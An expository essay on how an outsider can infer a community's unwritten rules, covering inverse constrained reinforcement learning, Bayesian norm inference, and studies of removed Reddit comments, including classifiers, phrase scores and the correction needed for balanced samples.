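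Suppose that 20% of a forum's posts would be advertisements if no rule banned them, and a reader finds none in 50 posts. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about 0.000014. If a rule bans advertisements and everybody obeys it, she is certain to find none, so the rule makes her observation about 70,000 times as likely. If only 1% of posts would be advertisements, she would find none in 50 with probability 0.6 even without a rule, so the rule makes her observation only 1.65 times as likely. A reader who thought beforehand that one forum in a hundred has such a rule would be 99.9% sure of it in the first case and less than 2% sure in the second. Scobee and Sastry instead assume that all candidate constraints are equally likely beforehand.

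With no limit on the candidate rules, the method always forbids everything that nobody was seen doing, which is useless. On a forum, it would ban every sentence that no one has written yet. As with Gold's theorem, much depends on which rules the learner considers. One remedy is to penalise large sets of constraints, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this penalty in its objective. Scobee and Sastry avoid comparing every possible combination by adding constraints one at a time. At each step, they choose the single state, action or feature that accounts for the most behaviour still unexplained, and they stop when the next constraint would barely improve the fit. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and step-by-step search.

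They tested the method on a simulated grid of 81 squares, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 journeys, it recovered several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Few agents heading for that corner would have moved that way even if allowed, so the absence of such moves was little evidence of a ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. A lower stopping threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked marking more squares wrongly.

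Scobee and Sastry learned the volunteers' reward from people crossing the same room when it was empty. The equivalent for a forum would be a record from before the rule existed, which an outsider seldom has. She can use similar forums instead, but their members may want different things. For example, a forum for retired librarians may contain no advertisements, even without a rule against them, because its members have nothing to sell.

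### Leaky enforcement

So far, the example has assumed that no advertisement survives. Suppose instead that 20% of submitted posts are advertisements and that moderators remove a tenth of them. Of every 100 posts, 98 remain, and 18 of those, about 18.4%, are advertisements. The reader would expect to see nine in 50 posts and would naturally conclude that advertising is allowed. Even if she knew that exactly 20% of submitted posts were advertisements, she would need about 2,400 posts for the difference between 20% and 18.4% to reach two standard errors. An estimate from other forums would hardly be accurate enough to detect the difference.

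The table shows how this changes with the detection rate, if members keep submitting advertisements at the same rate.

| Detection rate | Advertisements among retained posts | Expected number in 50 posts | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 9.2 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 5.6 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.2 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.12 | 12% |

At a detection rate of 90%, a human reader would notice that advertisements are much rarer than elsewhere. Scobee and Sastry's method would still reject a rule against them 71% of the time, because a single surviving advertisement rules it out. They acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. The method currently suits norms that members obey voluntarily, which do not appear in a removal log.

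### Forbidden states and unavoidable failure

Even when everyone complies perfectly, the constraint an observer infers may be broader than the actual rule. Suppose a driver in a forest must not hit a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit one. A car two metres from a trunk at full speed has not yet failed, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all other states from which failure is unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference from safe demonstrations recovers this tube.

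They first show that avoiding the failure set is equivalent to avoiding the tube, because the tube contains every crash and entering it makes a crash certain. The best safe way of driving is therefore the same under either rule, so no record of safe driving can show which rule the driver follows.

They then ask which of the two sets a typical algorithm would return. The algorithm compares the expert with a learner that pursues the same reward without any constraint. Both act partly at random, so the learner sometimes visits each state, and the expert sometimes visits each state except those inside the tube. The algorithm scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. This score is infinite inside the tube, which the expert never visits, and finite everywhere else. The inferred constraint is therefore exactly the tube, if the algorithm solves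 its optimisation problems perfectly and the demonstrations cover everything outside the tube.

Qadri and colleagues also tested this with a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 pairs of starting points and destinations. For an agile car, the inferred region nearly matched the obstacle. It was larger for a car with less than half the control over its speed and steering. In both cases the region resembled the tube they had computed separately, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. A constraint learned from the sluggish car would make the agile one take needlessly wide detours. They suggest learning constraints from several vehicles that handle differently and keeping only the region that all of them avoid.

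The theorem covers only vehicles, but it suggests an analogy with posters who stay well clear of breaking a rule. Suppose a forum forbids personal insults but allows sarcasm. Members who are unsure what moderators count as an insult may avoid sarcasm altogether, and an outsider who noticed its absence would infer a stricter rule than the real one. However, a car in the tube is certain to crash, whereas a sarcastic post only runs some risk that a moderator will read it as an insult. A closer parallel might be a topic that always leads to insults, so that members who want to avoid the insults have to avoid the topic.

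The parallel to the proposed remedy is to look at what long-standing members avoid. They probably know better than newcomers how far they can go, so what they avoid should be a better guide to the actual rule. But moderators may forgive a regular for a remark they would remove from a stranger, in which case the regulars' behaviour would make the rule look too lax.

### Rules and preferences that look alike

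An outsider who sees no advertisements may also wonder whether members are forbidden to post them or just don't want to. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies a related problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and has to infer the reward.

Without constraints, and with the kind of randomness Ziebart's model assumes, an observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts a matching amount for leaving it, which changes the reward but not the best course of action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this guarantee generally fails when there are constraints. They also show that, under mild conditions, a person acting under a limit behaves exactly like someone who has no limit but loses a suitable amount of reward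 for each unit of the limited thing.

Suppose a forum limits the average number of links in a member's posts. A member who likes links but keeps to the limit may post just as many as one who finds them mildly annoying to add. If the moderators abolish the limit, the first member will post more links and the second will not. A mild dislike of links would perfectly explain how both members behaved under the limit, but an observer who relied on that explanation would not predict the first member's change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward carries over to arbitrary new circumstances and constraints only if the observer has recovered it up to a constant. An outsider studying a forum has less information than the observer in their proof, because she also has to infer the constraints.

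### Methods from 2026

Comparing people who want different things should help separate rules from preferences. If gardeners, programmers and shopkeepers all avoid the same kind of post, a shared rule explains this better than coincidentally similar tastes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska et al., 2026) applies this idea to a mixed set of demonstrations without labels showing who produced which. The method repeatedly sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group wants, and adds constraints that improve the fit across all the groups together.

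In their simulated grid, some agents prefer to walk on grass and others on rocks, and neither kind may enter water. The method recovered both preferences from ten journeys of each kind and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that no agent had visited. On a grid of 25 squares, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's approach and 0.36 for the method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

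Distinguishing the two groups seems to explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues treated all the agents as one group, the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups, and the error varied between runs by more than this difference. Their method may do better because it learns the reward, which the version of Scobee and Sastry's approach used for comparison takes as given. Their method also handles only absolute prohibitions, so it still cannot infer a rule that members occasionally break.

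*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for learning constraints without examples of forbidden behaviour. Some earlier methods needed a second dataset that might include violations, which can be dangerous to collect with real robots. This method uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves, then uses the model to generate nearby movements that would have earned more reward. It treats these movements as probable violations because the expert did not choose them.

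The method also uses a condition from optimisation theory. If a person is doing as well as the rules allow, either no small change would bring more reward, or she is at the edge of what is permitted and any improvement would cross it. Experts therefore reveal the boundary where they stop even though going further would bring more reward. In simulated robot control, the method recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that learn from fixed data, and led to safer behaviour afterwards.

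To apply this method to a forum, a researcher would write more rewarding versions of members' posts, for example by adding a link to the member's shop, and treat those versions as probably forbidden. But members do not optimise their posts as a controller optimises a robot's path. Many leave out a profitable link because they never thought of adding one, and the method would count each omission as evidence of a rule.

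### Learning norms from those who follow them

People regularly infer norms from how others behave. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans short illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a restaurant without taking a tray to the return station, and a second diner sees this and may or may not object. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after the first diner left, and more likely again if the second asked the first to take the tray back. They gave similar answers about littering. Their average judgments correlated at about 0.94 with the predictions of a model in which everyone present shares a norm, and the norm affects both what people want and what they do. Many participants were sure of these norms before the story began, so the experiment is better evidence of how people revise their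 beliefs about familiar norms than of how they discover unfamiliar ones.

A reader who finds a surviving advertisement cannot tell whether a moderator saw it. If a moderator saw it and left it up, she should become much less confident that the group has a rule against advertising, but if no moderator saw it, she should hardly change her mind.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, designed a procedure for a software agent that joins a group whose members follow its rules. The newcomer has a library of plans for reaching different goals. It watches another agent, works out which goal that agent is pursuing, and lists all the other ways of reaching it. Anything the observed agent did is permitted. Anything that appears only in the alternatives may be prohibited, and anything that every agent does on the way to a certain goal may be obligatory. If travellers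 from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although the library contains such a route, the newcomer will suspect that passing through London is prohibited.

One violation would remove a true prohibition from the list, so Oren and Meneguzzi also propose a version that compares how often agents avoided something with how often they did it, and infers a prohibition if the ratio exceeds a threshold. This tolerates occasional violations but does not solve the problem of incomplete enforcement. In the advertising example, the ratio of retained posts without advertisements to those with them is 4.4 to 1, and it would be 4 to 1 without any rule. Choosing a threshold between these numbers requires already knowing how often members advertise when they are free to.

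Oren and Meneguzzi's procedure can also mistake an unreachable place for a prohibited one. If the only two squares leading to a third are forbidden, no compliant agent enters the third, and the procedure lists it as forbidden too. They consider this harmless because a compliant agent couldn't get there anyway, but it matters to someone who wants to know the actual rule, and it would matter to everyone if a new path opened. They report only briefly on a test of an earlier version, which found the norms of a simulated road network when all drivers complied but produced many false obligations when given data on few journeys.

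Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested a probabilistic approach more thoroughly. In their simulation, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow up to five norms, such as not taking apples from other agents' territory and requiring cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches for 300 steps and considers 68 possible norms. It assumes that all agents pursue their own interests within shared norms, so when an agent passes up an apple in another's territory, the newcomer raises its estimate of the probability that a norm forbids taking it. Agents don't punish each other, so the newcomer learns only from what the others do and don't do.

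Earlier methods that learned habits through sanctions needed millions of steps. With all five norms in force, the newcomer learned 83% of them on average, counting a norm as learned once its probability reached 95%. However, only 32% of the norms it learned were real. That works out to about thirteen learned norms, four real and nine not. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6% of the norms the newcomer learned were real.

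Some of the false norms were consequences of true ones. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving about then was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer also learned overlapping versions of the same rule, because it estimated each norm's probability separately and did not consider whether another norm already explained the evidence. It underestimated the probability of one true norm, an obligation to pay the cleaners in apples. The agent who owed the payment often failed to catch up with the cleaner, and the newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

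An outsider reading a forum would probably make both kinds of mistake. If moderators remove insults promptly, long arguments may disappear as well, and she could infer a rule against them. Yet a mistaken inference can become correct if the members share it. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put together three learners who started with no norms. The learners watched one another, tried out possible norms, and came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose.

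### What members vote for

Unlike the grid worlds, Reddit records how readers responded to each comment. Members vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) use these scores to measure unwritten norms in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They follow the return potential model from social psychology, which plots the approval a person can expect against how far she takes a behaviour.

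Sarcastic and serious comments also differ in subject and timing, so comparing them directly would mislead. Park and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite existing comments at five levels of one dimension at a time, such as from very toxic to very supportive. The other dimensions were politeness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. For each subreddit, they trained a second model on real scores to predict how members would receive a comment. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so they attribute the three extra points to formality.

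The results fit what is known about the communities. Members of r/askscience prefer serious, supportive comments, and its parody r/shittyaskscience values support less. In the political subreddits, predicted approval falls steeply as comments become more casual. Given two real comments, the prediction model picked the one with the higher score 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its prediction for any single rewrite is therefore unreliable, though averages over thousands of rewrites can still show a trend. The rewrites are another source of error, since people familiar with the subreddits considered 71% of them suitable to post there, compared with 91% of the original comments.

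The training data has a survivorship problem because Park and colleagues excluded deleted comments. They also did not model the role of moderators, which they list as a limitation. Where moderators remove nearly all toxic comments, the model has few real examples on which to base predictions about toxic rewrites. The missing comments probably include some that members would have voted down most heavily, which may also affect the finding that every community rewards more than it punishes.

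Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, studied what communities encourage. They took 100 comments from each of 80 subreddits for 2016 and another 100 for 2022, all from the top 5% by score. They showed each comment, with the one it replied to, to the language model GPT-4o and asked for up to three keywords explaining its success. Grouping similar keywords left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the values the model had named were present.

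Humour and being relatable were the only values that appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits in both years. Conciseness reached that level only in 2016. Most earlier software for recognising desirable comments checks for prosocial qualities such as politeness and support, and it missed 82% of the values on average. A moderator who used it to find model comments would overlook most of what members reward.

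The model extracted humour as a keyword from 51% of the comments from 2016 and 34% of those from 2022. These figures don't measure how much members reward humour, because the model extracted keywords only from successful comments. If half of ordinary comments in 2016 were also jokes, being funny gave a comment no advantage. Goyal and colleagues also excluded every comment that moderators or authors had deleted, so their list contains only what members liked among the remaining comments.

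### Approved, tolerated and unseen posts

Votes give an outsider some help in telling which retained posts moderators approved, which they tolerate and which they never saw. Because readers cast the votes, a high score shows that members approve of a post, but it is only indirect evidence that moderators do.

A high vote count is indirect evidence that a moderator has seen a comment. If a comment has thousands of votes, a moderator has probably seen it, because any of its many readers could have reported it. Suppose that 40% of comments of a certain kind violate a norm and that moderators remove every violation they review. About 3% of the remaining comments are violations in a crowded thread where moderators review 95% of comments, compared with about 39% in a quiet thread where they review 5%. The survival of a popular comment is therefore much stronger evidence that the norms allow it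 than the survival of an obscure one, even if the wording is identical.

Votes are much less help in separating posts that moderators tolerated from posts they never saw. A comment with a score of minus 40 was certainly read and disliked, but the moderators may have decided that it broke no rule or may never have opened the thread. A score near zero is even more ambiguous, because a comment with 50 votes each way has the same score as one with no votes.

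Members and moderators can also disagree. The rules of r/askscience forbid jokes, although humour is the most widespread value that Goyal and colleagues found across Reddit. If a joke there received a thousand upvotes before a moderator removed it, that would be strong evidence that the rule was unpopular, but a study of retained comments would not include it.

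## Inferring rules from removed posts

A post copied before moderators removed it is more direct evidence of a rule than the absence of a kind of post, but the reader still has to work out why it was removed. A removed comment may contain an insult, a link and a joke, and any of them could be the reason. Researchers therefore collect many removed posts and look for what they have in common.

### One classifier for each community

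For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) built a collection of removed Reddit comments that several later studies reuse. From May 2016 to March 2017 they recorded comments as people posted them, checked each one after 24 hours, and kept the text of the 4.6 million that moderators had removed. They discarded 101,502 removal notices written by AutoModerator. They also discarded just over a million replies to removed comments, because moderators who remove a comment often remove all the replies beneath it too. They then kept only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals, which left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

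For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number of randomly chosen comments that were still up after a day. The classifiers represent a comment by averaging numerical codes for its words and short phrases, so they can learn vocabulary but not how an argument develops.

Their average F1 score was 71.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed, and recall, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged. On a sample in which half the comments had been removed, a program that flagged every comment would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, so 71.4% is less impressive than it sounds.

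Chandrasekharan and colleagues then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments. Each classifier predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would remove the comment if somebody posted it there. A comment removed from a basketball forum received a prediction for r/askscience, r/politics and every other subreddit in the study. They did this because grouping the removed comments directly would mostly have sorted them by subject, since a comment removed from a basketball forum is usually about basketball.

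### Macro, meso and micro norms

A macro norm is one that moderators enforce across most communities on a platform. To find such norms, Chandrasekharan and colleagues selected the comments that nearly all of the 100 classifiers flagged. The original paper gives the threshold as 96 classifiers, but the follow-up dataset paper, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, gives it as at least 85. Both papers list the same eight norms, so either the result hardly depends on the threshold or one of the figures is wrong.

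They sorted the selected comments with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and asked it for ten topics. Three annotators read ten typical comments from each topic, wrote down independently which norm the comments broke, and then settled their disagreements. They arrived at norms against:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
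- telling other people that they are too sensitive
- abusing or criticising moderators
- attacking Reddit or a particular subreddit
- posting pornographic links
- expressing opposing views about Donald Trump, where the unwelcome side depends on the subreddit

To find narrower norms, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers flagged similar comments. Six groups contained between 3 and 43 subreddits, and r/AskReddit, r/askscience, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs each formed a group of one. For each group, they divided the share of its classifiers that flagged a comment by the share of all other classifiers that did. If 15 of a group's 18 classifiers flag a comment and 8 of the other 82 do, the ratio is about 8.5. They took the 1% of comments with the highest ratios and repeated the topic modelling and hand coding. They found 21 meso norms, which are the norms of the six larger groups,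 and 15 micro norms, which are those of the four single subreddits.

Some of these norms would surprise a newcomer. Moderators in two of the groups, which together contain 21 subreddits, remove comments that only express thanks, as Stack Overflow's moderators do. A group of 22 strictly moderated subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, has norms against jokes and personal reactions. r/askscience has a micro norm against theories remembered from high school.

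A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appears only at the meso level, in a group of three subreddits for videos and pictures. The same norm may have gone undetected in the other 97, because classifiers that rely on vocabulary would easily miss a comment like the published example, which sneers at immigrants without using a slur.

### Agreement among classifiers and among moderators

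The agreement is among classifiers, which can share the same mistakes, and nobody tested it by posting the comments in all 100 subreddits. The classifiers also made predictions only for comments that some moderator had already removed. The study did not test whether they would flag comments that moderators leave up. If they would flag thousands of obscene comments of this kind, the macro norm against personal attacks is looser than it appears.

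The norm about Trump shows how hard it is to interpret such agreement. The published example abuses his supporters in obscene terms. The study included at least five subreddits opposed to Trump, so if at least 96 classifiers flagged the example, some must have belonged to those subreddits. Those classifiers are unlikely to have learned to flag criticism of him, so the abuse seems a better explanation than the politics.

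Micro norms have a different weakness. Selecting comments that one classifier flags and the other 99 do not also tends to collect that classifier's errors. One of the micro norms for r/AskReddit prohibits references to history, and the example is a remark about the initials of Emperor Wilhelm II. The remark reads like an answer from a forum where people identify old objects, and one such forum was in the study. The moderators of a general question-and-answer forum are unlikely to object to history as such.

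The annotators did not have the moderators' reasons for the removals and could not see the surrounding conversation. They could not say which norm was involved in 32 of the 100 topics they examined, and dropped those topics. One meso norm supposedly forbids excessive hedging, and the example is a mild remark that somebody may have misread what others meant. Moderators may well have removed it while clearing out a whole quarrel. Chandrasekharan and colleagues excluded replies to removed comments, but not top-level comments removed along with an entire discussion. Reviews of whole conversations accounted for many of the entries in the public logs that Alipour and colleagues examined.

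The method also does not account for how active the moderators are. Suppose two subreddits have the same norms, but one has a large team that reads everything and the other has two people who act only on reports. The second subreddit's removals will mostly be comments that readers found offensive enough to report, so its classifier will learn a narrower set of norms. The retained comments used for training will also include violations that its moderators never saw, which is the problem positive-unlabelled learning addresses. A classifier also cannot learn norms that nobody breaks, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms.

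*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* turns the results into training data for other researchers. It ranks the removed comments by how well they fit each of the eight macro topics and publishes the top 5,000 for each, about 40,000 labelled comments in total. Because the labels come from the topic model, a norm gets 5,000 comments even if fewer broke it, and the same comment can appear under several norms. The paper defends the data partly by saying that human moderators made all the removals, but the original study could not distinguish their removals from AutoModerator's. Another limitation is that some communities accept comments that break a macro norm, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) points out.

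### Scoring phrases

"Personal attacks" is still too broad a description for a member to know whether her own community lets her call an argument stupid. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to find where each subreddit draws the line by estimating how strongly individual phrases predict removal there.

The researchers started from the 2018 collection, leaving out three subreddits that no longer exist. The collection contained only removed comments, so they added an equal number of retained ones from October and November 2016. Each subreddit had between 2,600 and 248,000 comments for training.

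A standard classifier gives one score for a whole comment and does not show which words were responsible. Kim and colleagues used the Partial Attention Transformer. During training, the program randomly splits each comment into a continuous stretch of words and the remaining text, with a placeholder marking the gap. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid question" and "You asked", followed by the placeholder. BERT, a language model from 2018, processes each part separately and scores it for removal and for retention. The program adds each score across the two parts and converts the sums into a probability.

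With only two outcomes, this amounts to adding log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of removal divided by the chance of retention. Suppose "a stupid question" has log-odds of 1.5 and the rest of the comment has −0.3. The total is 1.2, a removal probability of 77%. Training adjusts the model until these totals match the moderators' decisions. Because the model processes each part separately, it has to learn a useful score for each fragment. Afterwards, a researcher can enter a phrase alone, and in this example "a stupid question" would get a removal probability of 82%.

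To choose phrases, Kim and colleagues ran the models for 60 subreddits on 1,000 comments each and extracted the passages with high scores. They broke these into sequences of one to nine words or word fragments and kept the 10,000 most common of each length. Every subreddit's model then scored every phrase. The result is a large table, the CriteriaMatrix, from which these entries come:

| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
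|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Russian | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Tesla | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| holy shit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Trump's name predicts removal least in r/politics, where he was a normal subject of conversation. The word "Russian" scores high there, which Kim and colleagues attribute to users accusing one another of being Russian spies.

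They also grouped phrases whose scores rise and fall together across subreddits, and found nine kinds of personal attack. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had the highest average score, 0.84. Unwanted advice averaged 0.57, and phrases that question someone's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56. One subreddit had an unusually low score for advice, which Kim and colleagues suggest is because members of advice forums expect to be told what to do. The groups overlap considerably, so the boundaries between them are rough.

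### Predictions with and without the official rules

Phrase scores are informative about moderation only if they predict which comments are removed. Kim and colleagues tested several methods on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. AUC in the table is the chance that a method scores a random removed comment higher than a random retained one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
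| BERT trained on each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase model, comment in two parts | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase model, three words at a time | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BERT trained on all subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The phrase model performs almost as well as ordinary BERT when it can use long passages, but considerably worse when it averages scores for three words at a time. The entries in the CriteriaMatrix are mostly short, so the second result better indicates how much they capture. Training BERT on each subreddit separately raises F1 only from 0.73 to 0.81, which suggests that much of what it learns is common to many communities.

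Giving ChatGPT the official rules did not help on average. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most violations are things like incivility and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without being told, and because the official wording often leaves out the criteria moderators use to apply more specific rules. However, when they gave it the rules instead of only the name, they changed the question from whether moderators would delete the comment to whether the text was prohibited. The rules also presumably date from years after the removals. The comparison therefore can't show how much the rules contributed.

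In some subreddits, giving ChatGPT the rules clearly helped, but not enough to match BERT. In r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, BERT had an F1 of 0.82, while ChatGPT had 0.32 when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given its rules. Phrases such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use" had high scores there and fit the official rule against separate threads about a member's own team. But the same question might be welcome in a thread set aside for it, and the data do not show which thread a comment came from.

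In r/Games, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.57 and 0.70. The names of games and companies predicted removal. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which nobody could infer from a rule such as "Be civil". Place names such as "Utah" also had high scores, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement against off-topic comments.

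Criteria derived from removals can be much more informative than official rules and still readable. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had programs use examples to propose criteria for predicting human judgments, then applied the criteria with a language model or simple code. For removed posts on r/Jokes, the criteria scored 0.904, compared with 0.923 for their best model, which also learned directly from the text. Most of what distinguished removed jokes from retained ones could therefore be put into words.

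### Balanced samples and real removal rates

A score of 0.9 for a phrase could mean a 90% chance of removal only if moderators removed half of all comments. Kim and colleagues put the real share on Reddit at about 5% and acknowledge that balanced samples, in which half the comments are removed ones, may exaggerate some patterns.

Suppose 100 comments in the balanced sample contain a certain phrase, 90 of them removed and 10 retained. In the full stream there are 19 retained comments for every removed one, so each retained comment in the sample stands for 19. The 90 removals therefore belong with 190 retained comments, and the chance of removal is 90/280, or about 32%. In general, if s is the score on the balanced sample and r is the share of all comments that moderators remove,

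P(removed | phrase) = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)(1 − r))

The table gives the corrected chance of removal for three communities.

| Score on a balanced sample | If moderators remove 1% | If they remove 5% | If they remove 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 84% | 92% |

At a removal rate of 5%, a phrase needs a score of 0.95 to have a 50% chance of removal. The average score of 0.84 for direct insults becomes about a 22% chance, and the 0.56 for questioning someone's competence becomes about 6%, barely above the rate for all comments. The correction keeps phrases in the same order within one community but can reverse their order between communities, because a score of 0.9 where moderators remove 1% of comments means a lower chance of removal than a score of 0.8 where they remove 5%.

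The same effect applies to classifiers. Suppose one flags 80% of the comments that moderators remove and 20% of those they keep. On a balanced sample of 100 comments, it flags 40 of the 50 removed and 10 of the 50 kept, so its precision is 80%. In 1,000 ordinary comments, of which moderators remove 50, it flags 40 of those and 190 of the other 950, so its precision is 40/230, or 17%. A moderator would have to read almost six flagged comments to find one that her team would have removed. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about 4% of kept comments.

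Researchers in other fields have measured the same effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for balancing data, describes experiments with logistic regression, a standard classifier. Balancing made it greatly overestimate the probability of the rare class without ranking cases any better. Moving the threshold for flagging a case gave the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as balancing did. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

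The correction is exact only if balancing changes nothing but the proportions of removed and retained comments. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, explains that it works when researchers discard examples of the common class at random, but fails when they add artificial examples of the rare class, because these change what the class looks like. In the phrase study, the retained comments came from two months, so they were not a random sample of the whole period. The correction also assumes that the scores were accurate on the balanced sample. Kim and colleagues call them well calibrated, but F1 and AUC do not measure calibration.

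Even an accurate figure would measure how likely moderators are to remove a comment containing the phrase, not how likely the comment is to break a norm.

### Learned artefacts and real rules

A phrase can also predict removal because of how researchers gathered the data. In the phrase study, the removals covered ten months but the retained comments covered only two. A topic that people discussed mainly outside those two months would appear more often among the removals, even if moderators had nothing against it. Talk of Russian interference in the American election grew after November, which may partly explain the high score of "Russian" in r/politics.

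Spangher and colleagues found a more extreme case of this in their own data. They combined the 2018 collection with retained posts from nine subreddits, and an audit showed that each subreddit's retained posts covered between one and six days. A simple test classifier was using news events to tell the two sets apart. They then collected new retained posts spread evenly over the whole period and stripped out notices from bots and moderators. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.760 for five humour-related subreddits and from 0.834 to 0.808 for four about longer writing, so it kept most of its ability to predict removals. Two months of retained comments should cause less distortion overall than six days, but the effect on a single topical word could still be large.

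Word filters create another kind of ambiguity. Bots took 44% of the actions in the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, often because of a single word. One filter meant to stop discussion of transgender topics searched for "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched". Another removed a European's joke about his own body fat because he had called himself a "europoor". A phrase model trained on such removals could correctly learn that these strings lead to removal, but a human moderator might restore all of these comments. In some political subreddits, however, moderators rarely reversed removals for words such as "idiot", even when the writer was talking about himself, so the filter there may be a fair guide to what the community allows.

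*Who, Why, and How* counts many removals for low karma or a new account. These removals can also mislead a classifier, because including them in its training set trains it to treat ordinary sentences as forbidden.

The word "mod", short for moderator, is the hardest case. Its scores in the phrase study ranged from 0.18 to 0.99, with an average of 0.68, and exceeded 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues suspected that some classifiers would flag any mention of moderators, so they had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that used the word without blaming or criticising anyone. Of the 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. A moderation tool built on one of those 16 would flag harmless comments, such as a member thanking the moderators.

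This could reflect a real rule. One of the eight macro norms prohibits abusing or criticising moderators, and some moderators may want no public discussion of their work. Kim and colleagues checked the real comments in their dataset that mentioned "mod". In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of these comments, and in 34% they had removed more than 80%. Kim and colleagues consider this strong evidence that many communities have little tolerance for any talk about moderators.

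But the dataset is balanced, so these percentages need the same correction as the phrase scores. At an overall removal rate of 5%, 90% becomes 32% and 80% becomes 17%. Mentioning moderators would hardly be forbidden in a subreddit at the 80% mark, since about five in six such comments would stay up, though they would be removed more than three times as often as the average comment.

*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* does not necessarily contradict even this. In its sample of 100 subreddits, the average community removed 102 posts and comments that did not mention moderators for every one that did. That ratio alone doesn't give the risk of removal for a comment that mentions moderators, which also depends on how common such comments are. If moderators remove 5% of all comments and one removal in 103 mentions them, removed comments that mention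 moderators make up about 0.05% of all comments. If 1% of all comments mention moderators, about 5% of those are removed, the same rate as for other comments. If only 0.15% do, about a third are removed.

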